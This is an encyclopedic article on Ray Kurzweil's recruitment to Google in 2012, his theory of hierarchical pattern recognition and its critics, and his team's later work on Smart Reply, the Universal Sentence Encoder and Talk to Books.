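# Ray Kurzweil's hiring at Google in 2012 and the posts he held there

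## How Larry Page recruited Kurzweil, July to December 2012

Ray Kurzweil, born in 1948, is an American inventor and writer known for machines that read print aloud and for books forecasting that computers will match human intelligence. In December 2012 he joined Google as a director of engineering, a management grade shared by many people at the company. Larry Page, Google's co-founder and then its chief executive, recruited him after the two had discussed Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*. Kurzweil's task was to bring natural-language understanding to Google, so that computers could work with the meaning of ordinary human language and not only match its words. He later became Principal Researcher and AI Visionary. According to biographies from 2026, the job ended in 2025, after thirteen years.

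### Kurzweil and Page before the meeting

Most of what Kurzweil had built before 2012 turned language from one physical form into another. In 1974, according to Peter Judge's *AI Legend Ray Kurzweil Starts Today As Google Director Of Engineering*, he developed the first character-recognition software that could handle any typeface, and in 1976 he brought out the Kurzweil Reading Machine for blind people. A flatbed scanner took an image of the page, the software identified the letters, and a synthesiser spoke the words. Kurzweil directed the development of both the scanner and the synthesiser because neither existed in a usable form, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*. He went on to music synthesisers in 1984 and then to speech recognition, which Judge considers a much harder problem than making a computer talk. This work was good preparation for a job in language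 processing, with one gap, since a reading machine can identify the letters and pronounce a sentence correctly without understanding it.

Kurzweil published the forecasts in a series of books that began in 1990 with *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. He followed it with *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in 1999 and, six years later, *The Singularity Is Near*. The forecasts rest on his "law of accelerating returns", the claim that technology improves exponentially while people expect linear progress. He used it to predict human-level artificial intelligence in 2029 and a later "singularity" in which people and machines merge. By 2012 the public knew him better for these ideas than for the scanner. Shortly after the Google announcement, Ashlee Vance described him in Bloomberg Businessweek as a quasi-religious figure with a following among wealthy technologists.

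Page was closer to this way of thinking than most chief executives. Vance quotes a 2004 interview in which Page invited people to imagine a brain "augmented by Google", with a phone that whispers the answer to a question its owner has only thought of. Page also gave more than $250,000 to help set up Singularity University, which Kurzweil had founded with Peter Diamandis, the creator of the XPRIZE Foundation. At the school, on NASA-managed land a couple of miles from Google's campus, students spent ten weeks hearing lectures on biotechnology, robotics and AI and then created a start-up. Its faculty included employees of Google, Cisco and Nokia, according to the technology news site Vator. Kurzweil had also given a talk at Google in 2009, three years before he went to see Page.

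### The July meeting

Page and Kurzweil met in July 2012 to talk about Kurzweil's book *How to Create a Mind*, which was still some months from publication. In it, Kurzweil argues that the neocortex, the outer layer of the mammalian brain, is a hierarchy of many similar pattern-recognising units, and that engineers can build a machine on the same plan. He wanted to start a company to try this. An account from the following spring appears in Press and Appearances' *Deep learning* (2013), an extract from an MIT Technology Review article on a website that collects coverage of Kurzweil. Page had already read an early draft of the book. Kurzweil told him that the company would build a computer that could understand language and then make inferences and decisions on its own. It soon became obvious that the project needed data and computing power on Google's scale. Page said he could try to give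 Kurzweil "some access to it", but that this would be very difficult to arrange for an independent company. He suggested that Kurzweil come to Google instead, and Kurzweil decided quickly.

Vance thought the job offered Kurzweil money, which he had "never really had before". Page reportedly made a different argument. A program that learns language from examples needs a huge number of them and many machines to process them. Google had both, in its copy of the web and the data centres behind its search engine. A new company could have raised capital from investors and still lacked these. With the partial access that Page mentioned, it would have depended on Google's goodwill for both.

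Joining Google was still an unusual step for Kurzweil, who was 64 and had never held a job except at his own companies. He had worked for himself since college. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *An Oral History Interview with Ray Kurzweil, Part 4 of 4*, he recalls that as a second-year student he wrote a system for matching high-school students with colleges, ran it for tens of thousands of them, and sold it to the publisher Harcourt, Brace and World. He started Kurzweil Computer Products in 1973, three years after graduating, and later founded other firms. He worked from a laboratory in Boston for much of the next four decades, so joining Google also meant moving to California.

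### Who approached whom

Accounts of the meeting agree on the outcome but differ on what led to it. According to CSQ's *Ray Kurzweil*, a magazine profile from about 2014, Page read a pre-publication copy of the book, and Kurzweil then asked him to invest in developing its ideas. Page replied, "Why don't you do it here at Google?" Benton's *Meet Google's futurist-in-chief*, a short summary of a news article, says Kurzweil went to the meeting to give Page an advance copy and was looking for an investment in a company that would reverse-engineer the brain. A second extract from the same article, Press and Appearances' *Meet Google’s futurist-in-chief* (2014), adds that Page invited him to do the work at Google. The Technology Review account mentions the plan for a company but no request for money.

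The disagreement about the book is minor, since Kurzweil could easily have sent a draft ahead and brought a later copy with him. The request for money matters more. If Kurzweil came only to discuss his ideas, then Page spotted a possible employee and made him an offer. If he came for capital, Page responded to his pitch for a project with a counter-offer of a job. The second reading is probably nearer the truth, because both of the 2014 accounts include the request and nothing in the 2013 account rules it out. It is still fair to say that Page recruited Kurzweil, who "wasn't looking for a job" according to the Technology Review article, but Page did not go out searching for someone to run a language project.

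This story seems to come mainly from Kurzweil, which is some reason for caution. Journalists quote Page differently from one article to the next, as one would expect if Kurzweil was recalling a private conversation. Page does not appear to have told the story publicly, and Google's comment on the hire covered Kurzweil's merits but not how he was recruited. Kurzweil may give a longer account in his memoir, *My Exponential Life*, which BenBella Books plans to publish in July 2027.

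### The announcement

Viking published the book on 13 November 2012, according to How to Create Mind's *Book Summary*, on the book's website. On Friday 14 December, Kurzweil announced on his personal site that he would start at Google the following Monday, 17 December. Press and Appearances' *Ray Kurzweil joins Google as Director of Engineering* (2012), a news report from that Friday, describes his work there as focused on machine learning and language processing.

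9to5Google's *Futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google* (2012) reproduced Kurzweil's statement at length, much of it about forecasting. He recalled that in 1999 he had predicted self-driving cars and phones that answer questions within about a decade, and that people had called this unrealistic. Google had since demonstrated the cars, he wrote, and people were putting questions to their Android phones. The phone prediction was fairly accurate, but the car prediction was less so, since Google was still testing the cars and nobody could buy one. He now hoped to work on "some of the hardest problems in computer science" and make the next decade's unrealistic visions real. In the passages that reporters quoted, he mentioned neither the July meeting nor the company he had meant to found, so the first wave of coverage left out this background, the most useful information about the hire.

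Google left the announcement to Kurzweil, and its director of research, Peter Norvig, responded when reporters asked. In a statement to Vator, Norvig credited Kurzweil with achievements in character recognition, speech recognition and machine learning, and mentioned the reading machine that Stevie Wonder used. He added that Google appreciated Kurzweil's "ambitious, long-term thinking" and expected his approach to problem-solving to be valuable to its current projects. He did not name any of those projects or mention the singularity or Kurzweil's books.

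Some later articles, including the Technology Review piece and the CSQ profile, date his start to January 2013. Kurzweil's own announcement is better evidence, and in Judge's headline he starts "today" as a Google director. He may have joined the payroll a week before Christmas and begun working in earnest in the new year, after moving from Boston. This is a guess, but it would explain both dates.

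### "Google's chief engineer"

Kurzweil wrote that he was joining "as Director of Engineering", capitalized and without an article. To readers who did not know Google's job grades, this looked like a single post at the top of the company's engineering staff. AFP headlined its report *Famed futurist to direct engineering at Google* (2012), although the text used Kurzweil's own wording. The Next Web's *Renowned futurist Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on machine learning* (2012) called him "its new Director of Engineering". Motherboard's *Did Google Hire Ray Kurzweil to Produce Skynet?* went further and asked why a company built by young engineers had picked him "to lead their engineering department", though Google had not put him in charge of it. Judge called the same post "a head of engineering", "a director of technology" and "director of engineering" within a few lines.

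Other writers got the title right at the time. Vance called Kurzweil "a director of engineering" rather than "the director", as did Technology Review a few months later. But the mistake persisted. *Creating sentient machines with 'deep learning' AI technology*, from IEET, a think tank sympathetic to Kurzweil's ideas, calls him "Google's chief engineer". Benton's summary wrongly describes him as the head of the company's artificial intelligence efforts.

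The inflated title also lent Google's authority to Kurzweil's personal opinions. The Irish Times, for example, ran the headline *Nanobots will live in our brains in the 2030s, says Google boss*. Kurzweil had been making predictions of this kind long before he had an employer, but anyone who read only the headline would have taken this one for a statement from the company's leadership. The Motherboard writer similarly concluded from the hire itself that Google wanted to create sentient computers and was ready to bring on the singularity.

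### Working post or famous name

Commentators who understood the title still disagreed about what Google gained by hiring Kurzweil. Vance compared him to two senior technology celebrities already at the company, the internet pioneer Vint Cerf, whom Google employed as an "evangelist", and the economist Hal Varian. An evangelist's job is to appear in public, but Varian was a well-known academic with a working post as Google's chief economist, so the comparison need not imply that Kurzweil was hired for publicity. Vance also saw practical reasons to hire Kurzweil, who had been a programming prodigy, had built scanners and synthesisers that people bought, and had worked on AI software for stock traders.

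mathbabe's *Singularity Institute and Google* (2013), a blog post from the end of January, was much harsher. It correctly pointed out that Kurzweil's title did not put him over everyone in engineering, but complained that a high position for such a man should end any engineer's hope of promotion on merit. It argued that Google had reached the age at which companies hire "thought leaders" who suit the leadership's agenda and with whom nobody could work. In *Ray Kurzweil joins Google to work on AI*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, one writer had a milder worry, that Kurzweil had become more of a philosopher than a technical person, but wondered whether a new philosophical approach might be just what AI needed.

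Several critics thought more highly of Kurzweil as an inventor than as an author, so for them the value of the hire depended on which kind of work he did at Google. A commentary republished by the Center for Genetics and Society calls him a genius as an inventor, whose work helped make some of Google's computing feats possible, but a "sci-fi Deepak Chopra" as an author, after the writer on alternative medicine. Mitch Kapor, a Silicon Valley entrepreneur, had a similar complaint about Singularity University. He told Vance that he found interesting work on technology there, mixed with "very silly woolgathering".

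Early commentators had little to go on. Engadget's *Ray Kurzweil becomes a Googler, named Director of Engineering* noted that no specifics about his projects had surfaced, and the Next Web writer wondered whether he might help with Google Glass, the company's computerised spectacles, or Google Now, its phone assistant. The theory that Google hired Kurzweil for publicity fits his fame but fits Google's conduct less well. A company that wanted publicity would hardly have left him to break the news on his own website and then sent reporters only a few sentences from its research director. The July conversation, which these commentators did not discuss, also counts against the theory if Kurzweil's account is right, because he had a technical project in mind before there was any job. But that did not prove he could still carry it out, and it was reasonable to doubt how much of an engineer he remained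 at 64. In December 2012 neither he nor Norvig had said publicly whether he would have a team.

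## The task: bringing language understanding to Google

Kurzweil and Page agreed on a one-sentence job description: "to bring natural language understanding to Google". The earliest article that seems to include it is a Wall Street Journal interview of 12 April 2013, almost four months after he started. Kurzweil had already said in *Q&A* (2013), an interview from 23 January, that he would be "enabling computers to understand natural language", and coverage the previous December had mentioned language processing. The job description named no product, deadline or method, and later accounts made the task more ambitious. By 2014, Search Engine Land's *Ray Kurzweil’s Job At Google*, which drew on his interview with the Guardian, described his sole task as making Google's computers at least as good at language as people.

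### What search did with words in 2012

Search engines of the time worked mainly from the words on a page. They indexed which pages contained which words, found the pages that shared words with the query, and ranked them by signals such as how many other sites linked to them. In the January interview, Kurzweil objected that someone who writes an article is not just producing "a bag of words". In the technical sense of that term, a bag-of-words program records which words a text contains and how often, but ignores their order, so it treats "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" as the same.

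For example, suppose someone types "who bought Kurzweil's scanning company". One page has the answer, Xerox, in the sentence "Xerox acquired Kurzweil Computer Products, a maker of character-recognition software". Another page has "Kurzweil bought back the company from Lernout & Hauspie", which is about a different business that made reading software for people with disabilities. The second sentence shares three words with the query and the first only one, so a program that counts matches ranks the wrong page first. To get this right, a program needs the information that acquiring is a kind of buying and that character-recognition software works on scanned pages. It also has to work out that the user wants to know who bought a company from Kurzweil, not what Kurzweil bought.

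Google's real search engine was better than this. It handled many synonyms and learned from the links between pages, so it might well have found the right page, but the user would still have had to look for the answer on it. In *How to Make a Mind*, a magazine extract from his book, Kurzweil (2013) gave the example of asking how many prime numbers there are under a million. A conventional search engine would return links to pages about the necessary algorithms, whereas Wolfram|Alpha, which computes answers from hand-checked data, replied "78,498". Kurzweil wanted Google to answer questions directly too, but by reading billions of web and book pages and understanding their ordinary prose "at least on some level".

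### A hierarchy of pattern recognisers

His ideas about how to do this came from *How to Create a Mind*, which sets out what he calls the pattern recognition theory of mind. He had proposed its central idea, that the brain is essentially a pattern recogniser, in a paper he wrote at 14, according to Scientific American's *On TV, Ray Kurzweil Tells Me How to Build a Brain*.

The theory starts with the structure of the neocortex, which Kurzweil described in *Can we reverse-engineer the brain?*, an interview with O'Keefe (2013), as a module of roughly 100 neurons repeated about 300 million times. The book also gives the figure of 300 million. He argued that every module runs the same algorithm, whether it processes sights, sounds or ideas. He knew this contradicted much of neuroscience, which assigns different algorithms to different regions. His evidence included people blind from birth, in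 whom a region that normally detects edges and shading processes language instead.

Each module recognises one pattern. Wadhawan (2014) reproduces the book's account of the mechanism in a series of blog posts. A module receives signals from lower modules, each of which recognises one part of its pattern. If enough of them are active, it fires and sends a signal to every higher module whose pattern includes its own. When someone reads a printed word, the lowest modules respond to strokes, such as the crossbar of a capital A. The stroke modules feed a module for the letter A, and the letter modules feed one for the word APPLE. Kurzweil (2022) says in *A conversation on creating a mind* that modules much further up recognise abstract qualities such as irony, beauty and humour.

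Signals also travel down. In the book's example, which Wadhawan quotes, a reader has already seen A, P, P and L. The module for APPLE is missing only one input, so it sends a signal that lowers the amount of input the module for E needs to fire. The E module can then recognise a smudged E that it would otherwise have missed. Inhibitory signals have the opposite effect. A review on the site Fourmilab uses the same smudged letter to explain the theory, but says the brain may not literally work this way. The downward signals make the design attractive for a language program because so much of language is ambiguous without context.

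In Kurzweil's account, people learn such a hierarchy from experience, and can learn only one or two levels at a time. He therefore proposed to start a machine with networks already trained to recognise speech, printed characters and sentence structure. The machine would then read the same documents repeatedly and learn a more abstract level on each pass, much as people get more from a difficult book the second time. He also wanted a separate module to check everything the machine had learned for contradictions, and thought human brains lacked such a module. The project at Google could succeed even if the book's neuroscience was wrong, since a machine built to this plan might work without resembling the neocortex.

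### Hierarchical hidden Markov models

Kurzweil proposed building the hierarchy in software with the hierarchical hidden Markov model, a statistical method from his years in speech recognition. An ordinary hidden Markov model uses unreliable evidence to infer a sequence that a computer cannot observe directly. On a badly scanned page, for example, the hidden sequence is the printed letters, and the evidence is the marks that the scanner picked up. The model holds the probability that each letter follows the one before it and the probability that each letter produces a particular mark.

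Suppose the letter after an L is smudged. In this example, which uses invented figures, the scanner turns 60% of Cs but only 40% of Es into a smudge of this shape, so the shape alone suggests a C. But in the model's training text, E follows L 20% of the time and C follows L only 1% of the time. Multiplying the two probabilities gives 0.4 × 0.20 = 0.08 for E and 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 for C, so E is about thirteen times as likely.

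In the hierarchical version, each hidden item can itself be a model. A model of phrases has words as its items, each word contains a model made of letters, and each letter contains a model made of strokes. If the smudge comes after APPL and would fit E or Y equally well, the word could be APPLE or APPLY. But if the words before it are "she ate an", the phrase model gives APPLE a far higher probability, which also settles the letter as E. This calculation corresponds to the downward signal in Kurzweil's theory.

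In the dialogue on creating a mind, Kurzweil says the mathematics of the neocortex is "very similar" to these models. The dialogue is dated 2022 but must be about ten years older, since it calls IBM's Sequoia the fastest supercomputer. It also acknowledges an important weakness in most such models, which had a fairly fixed pattern of connections, whereas in his theory the brain builds its own hierarchy. The book's remedy was to tune the system with genetic algorithms, which produce many variants of a design, keep the best and recombine them.

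Kurzweil had a low opinion of neural networks, which learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between simple units. At the time, they were overtaking older methods in speech and image recognition, and Google had its own team working on them. By the spring of 2013 his opinion of them had improved somewhat, and he told Technology Review that he would use deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many layers, to handle the ambiguities of language.

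### The Knowledge Graph and the "cybernetic friend"

Kurzweil also meant to use the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of things and the relations between them. Google launched it in May 2012 with about 500 million entries. The Technology Review article put it at some 700 million topics, people and places, with billions of relations among them. In this database, "Xerox" and "Kurzweil Computer Products" are two entries, and "acquired" is the relation that joins them. Once a program has interpreted the question about the scanning company, it can look up the answer without consulting a web page. The hard part is turning the question into the right look-up, and a bigger database does not help much with that.

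The combination suited Kurzweil's argument in the book that an ideal system would join a pattern-recognising hierarchy to precisely organised data. He reported an estimate by Stephen Wolfram, the creator of Wolfram|Alpha, that self-learning systems get about 80% of answers right when they work well, compared with about 90% for Alpha. Kurzweil added that neither figure was a fair measure, because users learn which questions a system is good at and ask it those.

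His model for the learning half was Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the television quiz *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson understood a page less well than an educated person does, but it had processed 200 million pages and could recall all of them. Kurzweil took this as evidence that modest understanding becomes very useful at a large enough scale, which was also the argument for doing the work at Google. He wrote that a modified Watson might find a critic's list of the themes of *A Tale of Two Cities* but could not work them out from the novel itself.

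In January 2013 Kurzweil described a more personal product, a "cybernetic friend" that would draw on what its user read and wrote, including email, and bring answers before the user asked. Google Now already did a little of this by showing travel times or flight delays unprompted. In the dialogue Kurzweil expected that within three to five years there would be systems "listening in on your conversations, both spoken and written" and answering the questions that came up. This would require both better language technology and people willing to let Google's software read and listen to their private conversations.

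### Why language came first

Kurzweil gave several reasons for concentrating on language. Sentences have a nested structure that resembles the hierarchy he saw in thought, and he had spent most of his career on speech and text. The most persuasive reason is that a machine that can read can learn about any subject people have written about, whereas mastering vision or chess doesn't give a machine a way to learn other subjects.

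He also relied on a test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. A judge holds a written conversation with a person and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge cannot tell which is which. The judge can bring up anything, from a joke to a bereavement, so a machine would need something like the full range of human intelligence to keep up. On this view, complete language understanding and human-level AI are the same goal. Kurzweil also called the test a valid test of consciousness, a claim that a search company had no need to accept. An engineer can improve search a little in a few months, but Kurzweil did not expect anyone to finish the job of "understanding" language in Turing's sense for another sixteen years.

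He told O'Keefe that he had "consistently said 2029", and he thought humans would keep their emotional advantages longest, such as being funny or expressing love convincingly. He still held to that date in 2026, when it no longer seemed far-fetched. The Free Press Journal reported that October that Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) within two to three years. In November, according to Digg, his co-founder Shane Legg put the chance of what he calls "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50%.

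### The critics

Gary Marcus, a psychologist at New York University, reviewed the book for the New Yorker in late 2012 under the title *Ray Kurzweil's Dubious New Theory of Mind*. He argued that only the theory's name was new, because its ideas were in the spirit of the neocognitron, a layered model of vision from 1980, and closer still to the "hierarchical temporal memory" of Jeff Hawkins, an inventor who had also turned to brain theory. Marcus also wanted a working computer model as proof. He wrote that programmers had already built many similar systems, which had often performed poorly. Soon afterwards he discussed the review, and his own view that the mind is a "kluge", a clumsy assembly of parts, with Danaylov (2012) in *Gary Marcus on AI*. That view, if right, counts against starting from one algorithm repeated 300 million times.

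The charge of unoriginality is fair but not very damaging. Kurzweil acknowledges in the book that his theory resembles Hawkins's and argues that hidden Markov models are better at detecting patterns, and Google needed a method that worked more than it needed a new one. The lack of testing is a bigger problem. Kurzweil could point to his working speech-recognition products, but matching sounds to words is far from recognising irony, and he had no system that could do that. The science writer Matt Ridley defended him by recalling that engineers once scoffed at making circuits with features of one micron and had since reached 0.022. Ridley thought it foolish to bet against the emulation of a brain in silicon within a couple of decades. Marcus, however, doubted the theory, and Ridley's argument is a good reply only to doubts about whether the hardware will arrive.

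Simson Garfinkel, a computer scientist, said that Kurzweil's proposal was too vague to test and so did not deserve to be called a theory. He summed it up as "build something that can learn, then give it stuff to learn". He meant this as mockery, but it roughly describes how companies now make large language models.

Philosophers raised different objections to the theory. Colin McGinn argued in the New York Review of Books that pattern recognition belongs to perception and has little to do with imagination, reasoning or pain. He also disliked Kurzweil's habit of writing about neurons as if they were little people. The APPLE passage does this when one recogniser in effect asks another to "be on the lookout" for E. Prospect's *Delusions of a “besotted technophile”* found conceptual confusion throughout the book and described Kurzweil as barely aware of the objections to treating the mind as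 a computer. Most of these criticisms could be correct without affecting the development of a search engine.

One version of the complaint, that a program working from statistics never really understands anything, is relevant to the job. Kurzweil replied in the dialogue that people also resolve an ambiguous phrase by weighing how likely each reading is, so if using statistics rules out understanding, people don't understand either. This answers the objection to statistics in general, but leaves open whether Watson's statistics were rich enough to count as understanding.

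Boris Katz, who works on language-understanding machines at MIT, had a more practical objection. *Why Ray Kurzweil's Google Project May Be Doomed To Fail* (moon_unit2, 2013), a post on the forum Slashdot, summarised his view that the plan overlooked how human intelligence depends on a lifetime of experiencing the world. Kurzweil agreed that even a perfect copy of the neocortex would be useless without an education, but by education he meant mostly reading. Language models that learned mainly from text have since gone much further than Katz's objection would suggest, which supports Kurzweil on this point. However, those models are neural networks and owe little to the hidden Markov models he had recommended.

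## The team's place in Google and what it built, 2013 to 2022

### Research at Google in 2013

In 2013 Google had no single AI department for Kurzweil to head. In July 2012, the month Page and Kurzweil met, *Google's Hybrid Approach to Research* (Spector, Norvig and Petrov, 2012) had described how the company organized its research. Most often, a product team ran into an unsolved problem and did the research itself. Google also had a research group, which ran large services too and produced Google Translate and Voice Search. Researchers usually wrote production code from the first day, because elaborate prototypes would have delayed improvements for users.

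Google wanted research to benefit users "within a few years at most", and it tried to split longer projects into measurable steps. Spector and colleagues conceded that this probably favoured incremental work, and gave the self-driving cars as an exception. Kurzweil did not expect to finish his task until 2029, so the system was awkward for him unless he could find smaller things to release along the way.

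According to an older Technology Review *Q&A*, Norvig, the research director, oversaw about 100 computer scientists on projects as varied as medical records and machine translation. He said their main allegiance was to the product they were working on.

Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, co-founded Google Brain, the company's deep-learning team, in 2011, according to his staff page, *Jeffrey Dean*. He was leading the team when *Why Deep Learning Is Suddenly Changing Your Life* (Parloff, 2016) described its best-known early experiment. In 2012 a neural network running on 1,000 computers processed 10 million unlabelled images from YouTube videos, and one of its units came to respond strongly to cats. Google had two deep-learning projects in 2012 and more than 1,000 by September 2016. It bought DeepMind early in 2014 for more than $600 million, according to an MIT Technology Review article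 reposted on massless.info. DeepMind and Brain remained separate until the merger that Alba and Love (2023) reported.

Kurzweil led one team at Google and never ran its AI research. John Giannandrea ran machine learning and later search as well. Fortune (2015) reported that more than 100 teams were working with the machine-learning group, up from a handful a year earlier. In April 2018, Dean took over the AI half of Giannandrea's job (Engadget, 2018).

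### Kurzweil's team

Even in language, Kurzweil's group was one of several at Google. Google Research's *Natural Language Understanding Team* describes several groups working on the subject, and the Computer History Museum's *Google’s Dr. Fernando Pereira on Natural Language Understanding & Machine Learning* introduces Pereira as a Google vice president with another team of engineers working on it. Kurzweil signed a company blog post in 2017 as "Engineering Director, Google Research", which places his group in the research division by then.

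The group had about 35 people, according to a biography in *Advisory Board*, on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a nonprofit that Kurzweil advises. The figure seems to date from 2017. The same biography mentions Project Kona, an effort to write software "as linguistically fluent as you or me". Brian Strope, a speech researcher who had worked on Voice Search, is listed as an author with Kurzweil on most of the team's publications and seems to have led much of the technical work.

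It is less clear whom Kurzweil reported to. At a Council on Foreign Relations event in about 2017, transcribed as *The Future of Artificial Intelligence and its Impact on Society*, he called Larry Page "my first boss". Page was by then running Alphabet, Google's parent company, so the remark is better evidence of who hired Kurzweil than of who supervised him day to day. Google does not appear to have published a formal reporting line.

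For more than three years the public saw little of the team's work. In May 2016 Kurzweil told a Singularity conference that the team was making chatbots, according to Engadget's *Google and Ray Kurzweil are making chatbots together* (2016). One was named Danielle, after the heroine of his then-unpublished novel. Google does not seem to have released it. The team's first product to reach a large public was a new version of a feature that others at Google had invented.

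### The first Smart Reply

Smart Reply suggests up to three short answers to an incoming email, and the user can send one with a tap. At the Council on Foreign Relations, Kurzweil said that his team had "created" it. Google Research's *Computer, respond to this email* (2015) gives a different history, in which Bálint Miklós, a Gmail engineer, asked a machine-learning researcher whether such a thing was possible. The researcher thought it sounded "too much like passing the Turing Test", but Anjuli Kannan, an engineer on the researcher's team, built it. The paper on Smart Reply lists eleven authors, and Kurzweil is not one of them.

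Kannan's system used two recurrent neural networks, which process text one word at a time. The first turned the email into a list of numbers that captured its gist, and the second used those numbers to write a reply word by word. Early versions proposed "I love you" in reply to almost any email, because people write it so often that it was a safe guess. The engineers fixed this by penalizing replies that were common regardless of the incoming email. *Smart Reply* (Kannan, Kurach and colleagues, 2016) reported that the feature was assisting with 10% of mobile replies in Inbox, a separate Google email app. The feature was successful but expensive to run.

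### How the 2017 version chose a reply

Kurzweil's team helped people from the original project replace the computationally intensive part of Smart Reply. *Efficient Natural Language Response Suggestion for Smart Reply* (Henderson, Al-Rfou et al., 2017) describes the new system. Its nine authors include Strope and Kurzweil, along with László Lukács and Miklós, who had both worked on the first version.

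The new system kept most of the old procedure but changed how it picked replies from a fixed list. One network first checks whether an email is likely to get a short answer, so users don't get suggestions for newsletters and spam. The system then picks replies from the list, which Google had drawn from millions of common messages, and a last step removes near-duplicates.

Henderson and colleagues used what engineers now usually call a dual encoder. One encoder turns the email into an embedding, a list of numbers, and a second does the same for each reply. The embeddings are arranged so that texts that belong together score highly. The email encoder breaks the text into n-grams, short runs of words such as "did you" and "you manage", each of which has its own list of 320 numbers. It adds these lists together and passes the sum through three layers of a neural network, which produce 500 numbers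 for the whole message. The reply encoder has the same shape.

The score is the dot product of the two results, which is found by multiplying the numbers in matching positions and adding up the products. In the paper, S(x, y) is the score of reply y to email x.

For training, the engineers had about 300 million emails with the replies that people had really sent. Ideally the system would learn to score each true reply above every other possible reply, but there are far too many to compare. The engineers therefore trained it on small batches and used the replies to the other emails in the batch as wrong answers. A formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

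P(y | x) ≈ e^S(x, y) ÷ [e^S(x, y₁) + e^S(x, y₂) + … + e^S(x, y_K)]

Here K is the number of replies in the batch, including the true one. The example below uses an email from the paper, "Did you manage to print the document?", with an invented embedding of just (2, 1). The two wrong replies and all the other figures below are also invented.

| Reply in the batch | Embedding | Score | e^score | Probability |
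|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, it's done. (true reply) | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | 33.1 | 84% |
| See you at noon. | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | 4.5 | 11% |
| Congratulations! | (−0.5, 1.5) | 0.5 | 1.6 | 4% |

Training then slightly changes the numbers for the n-grams and in both encoders, so that the 84% rises and the other two percentages fall. After many millions of such changes, the embeddings of an email and a suitable reply give a high score even when the two share no words.

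Encoding emails and replies separately greatly reduces computation. With 50 emails and 50 replies in a batch, a dual encoder processes 100 texts and gets all 2,500 scores from one matrix multiplication. A joint model, which processes an email and a reply together, has to run 2,500 times. The saving is even larger once the system is in use, because Google can compute the embeddings of all the replies in advance and only has to encode the new email.

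Henderson and colleagues tested whether the dual encoder was less accurate than the joint model by hiding the true reply among 99 random ones, so a random guess would be right 1% of the time. With batches of 25, the joint model ranked the true reply first in 49% of cases and the dual encoder in 48%. But the dual encoder could handle batches of 50, and with those it reached 52%.

### Results in Gmail

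The main test was whether people clicked on the suggestions. The engineers tested a series of versions on Inbox users and compared each with Kannan's system, which is set at 100% in both columns.

| Version | Clicks per suggestion shown | Response time |
|---|---|---|
| Joint model scores every reply | too slow to try | 500% |
| Dual encoder makes a shortlist, joint model ranks it | 67% | 10% |
| Bonus for common replies | 88% | 10% |
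| Better training sample, separate networks for features such as the subject line | 104% | 10% |
| Dual encoder alone | 104% | 2% |
| Faster search through the stored replies | 104% | 1% |

The bonus for common replies addresses the reverse of the "I love you" problem. Common replies often appeared as wrong answers in other emails' batches, so training pushed their scores too low. For the printing question, the system without the bonus offered "It's printed", "I have printed it" and "Yes, all done". With the bonus it offered "Yes, I did", "Yes, it's done" and "No, I didn't", which are duller but more useful. The program cannot know whether anyone printed the document, so the user has to choose the true answer, and a separate rule ensures that two versions of "yes" come with a "no".

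The new system was a hundred times faster but only slightly better in quality. The paper does not give the number of clicks or a margin of error, and its abstract describes the two systems as equal in quality, although its conclusion favors the new one. Kurzweil said that the new system's efficiency made it feasible to offer Smart Reply in Gmail, according to The Kurzweil Library's *Google rolls out new ‘smart reply’ machine-learning email software* (2017). The headline gives the audience as more than a billion mobile users. That page, on Kurzweil's own site, credits his team only with the new version, and this is more accurate than what he told the Council on Foreign Relations.

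Lifeboat's biography also credits the team with 12% of mobile replies in Gmail. The number comes from *Efficient Smart Reply, now for Gmail* (Strope and Kurzweil, 2017), where it refers to Inbox before the new version came out, so it measures the success of Kannan's system.

### What remained of Kurzweil's theory

Strope and Kurzweil presented the new Smart Reply as an application of Kurzweil's theory of the brain, with a hierarchy of similar modules to suit the nested structure of language. The paper makes the same argument and cites *How to Create a Mind*.

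The product was a modest version of the plan. Its hierarchy had two levels, one that scored each feature of an email, such as the subject line or the body, and one that combined the scores. Signals ran only upwards, so it had no equivalent of the module for APPLE preparing the module for E. It was an ordinary neural network and used none of the hidden Markov models or genetic algorithms that Kurzweil had recommended in the book. Henderson and colleagues acknowledged that their dual encoder resembled a 2013 design for matching web searches to documents. The two-level structure may have helped, but the engineers introduced it together with a better training sample, so either could account for more of the jump from 88% to 104%.

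Kurzweil had complained in 2013 that an article is more than "a bag of words", but four years later his team was adding up what the paper calls a "bag of n-grams". N-grams preserve some word order, since "dog bites" and "bites dog" are different n-grams. In an early experiment, the engineers trained a second network to rebuild sentences from these sums alone. It reached a perplexity of about 1.2, which is close to perfect prediction of each next word (a perplexity of 1).

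Kurzweil told the Council on Foreign Relations that the system had to understand a message to answer it. The paper used a more practical standard, counting useful responses as evidence of understanding. In their blog post, Strope and Kurzweil discussed the message "That interesting person at the cafe we like gave me a glance", to which "Cool!" is a good answer only if the glance was friendly. They did not report how Smart Reply responded to it, but they found that the system could suggest apt replies that shared no keywords or synonyms with the email, which was hard for the search programs of 2012. This was progress on the job Page had given Kurzweil, though the system only chose short answers from a list.

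### Universal Sentence Encoder and Talk to Books

In 2018 the team applied the method outside email with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a ready-trained model that turned any sentence or short paragraph into an embedding. Google let outside programmers download it, so they could, for example, sort customer complaints by topic or find questions that meant the same thing without training a model of their own. Kurzweil was listed last of the thirteen authors on the paper that described it.

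Talk to Books, the public demonstration, let a user type a question or a statement and then looked for sentences in books that would make a good response. *Introducing Semantic Experiences with Talk to Books and Semantris* (Kurzweil and Bernstein, 2018) says that the program's models had trained on a billion pairs of sentences resembling conversation and that it searched more than 100,000 books. School Library Journal (2018) put the collection at 600 million sentences. Google released Talk to Books with Semantris, a word-association game that ran on the same technology.

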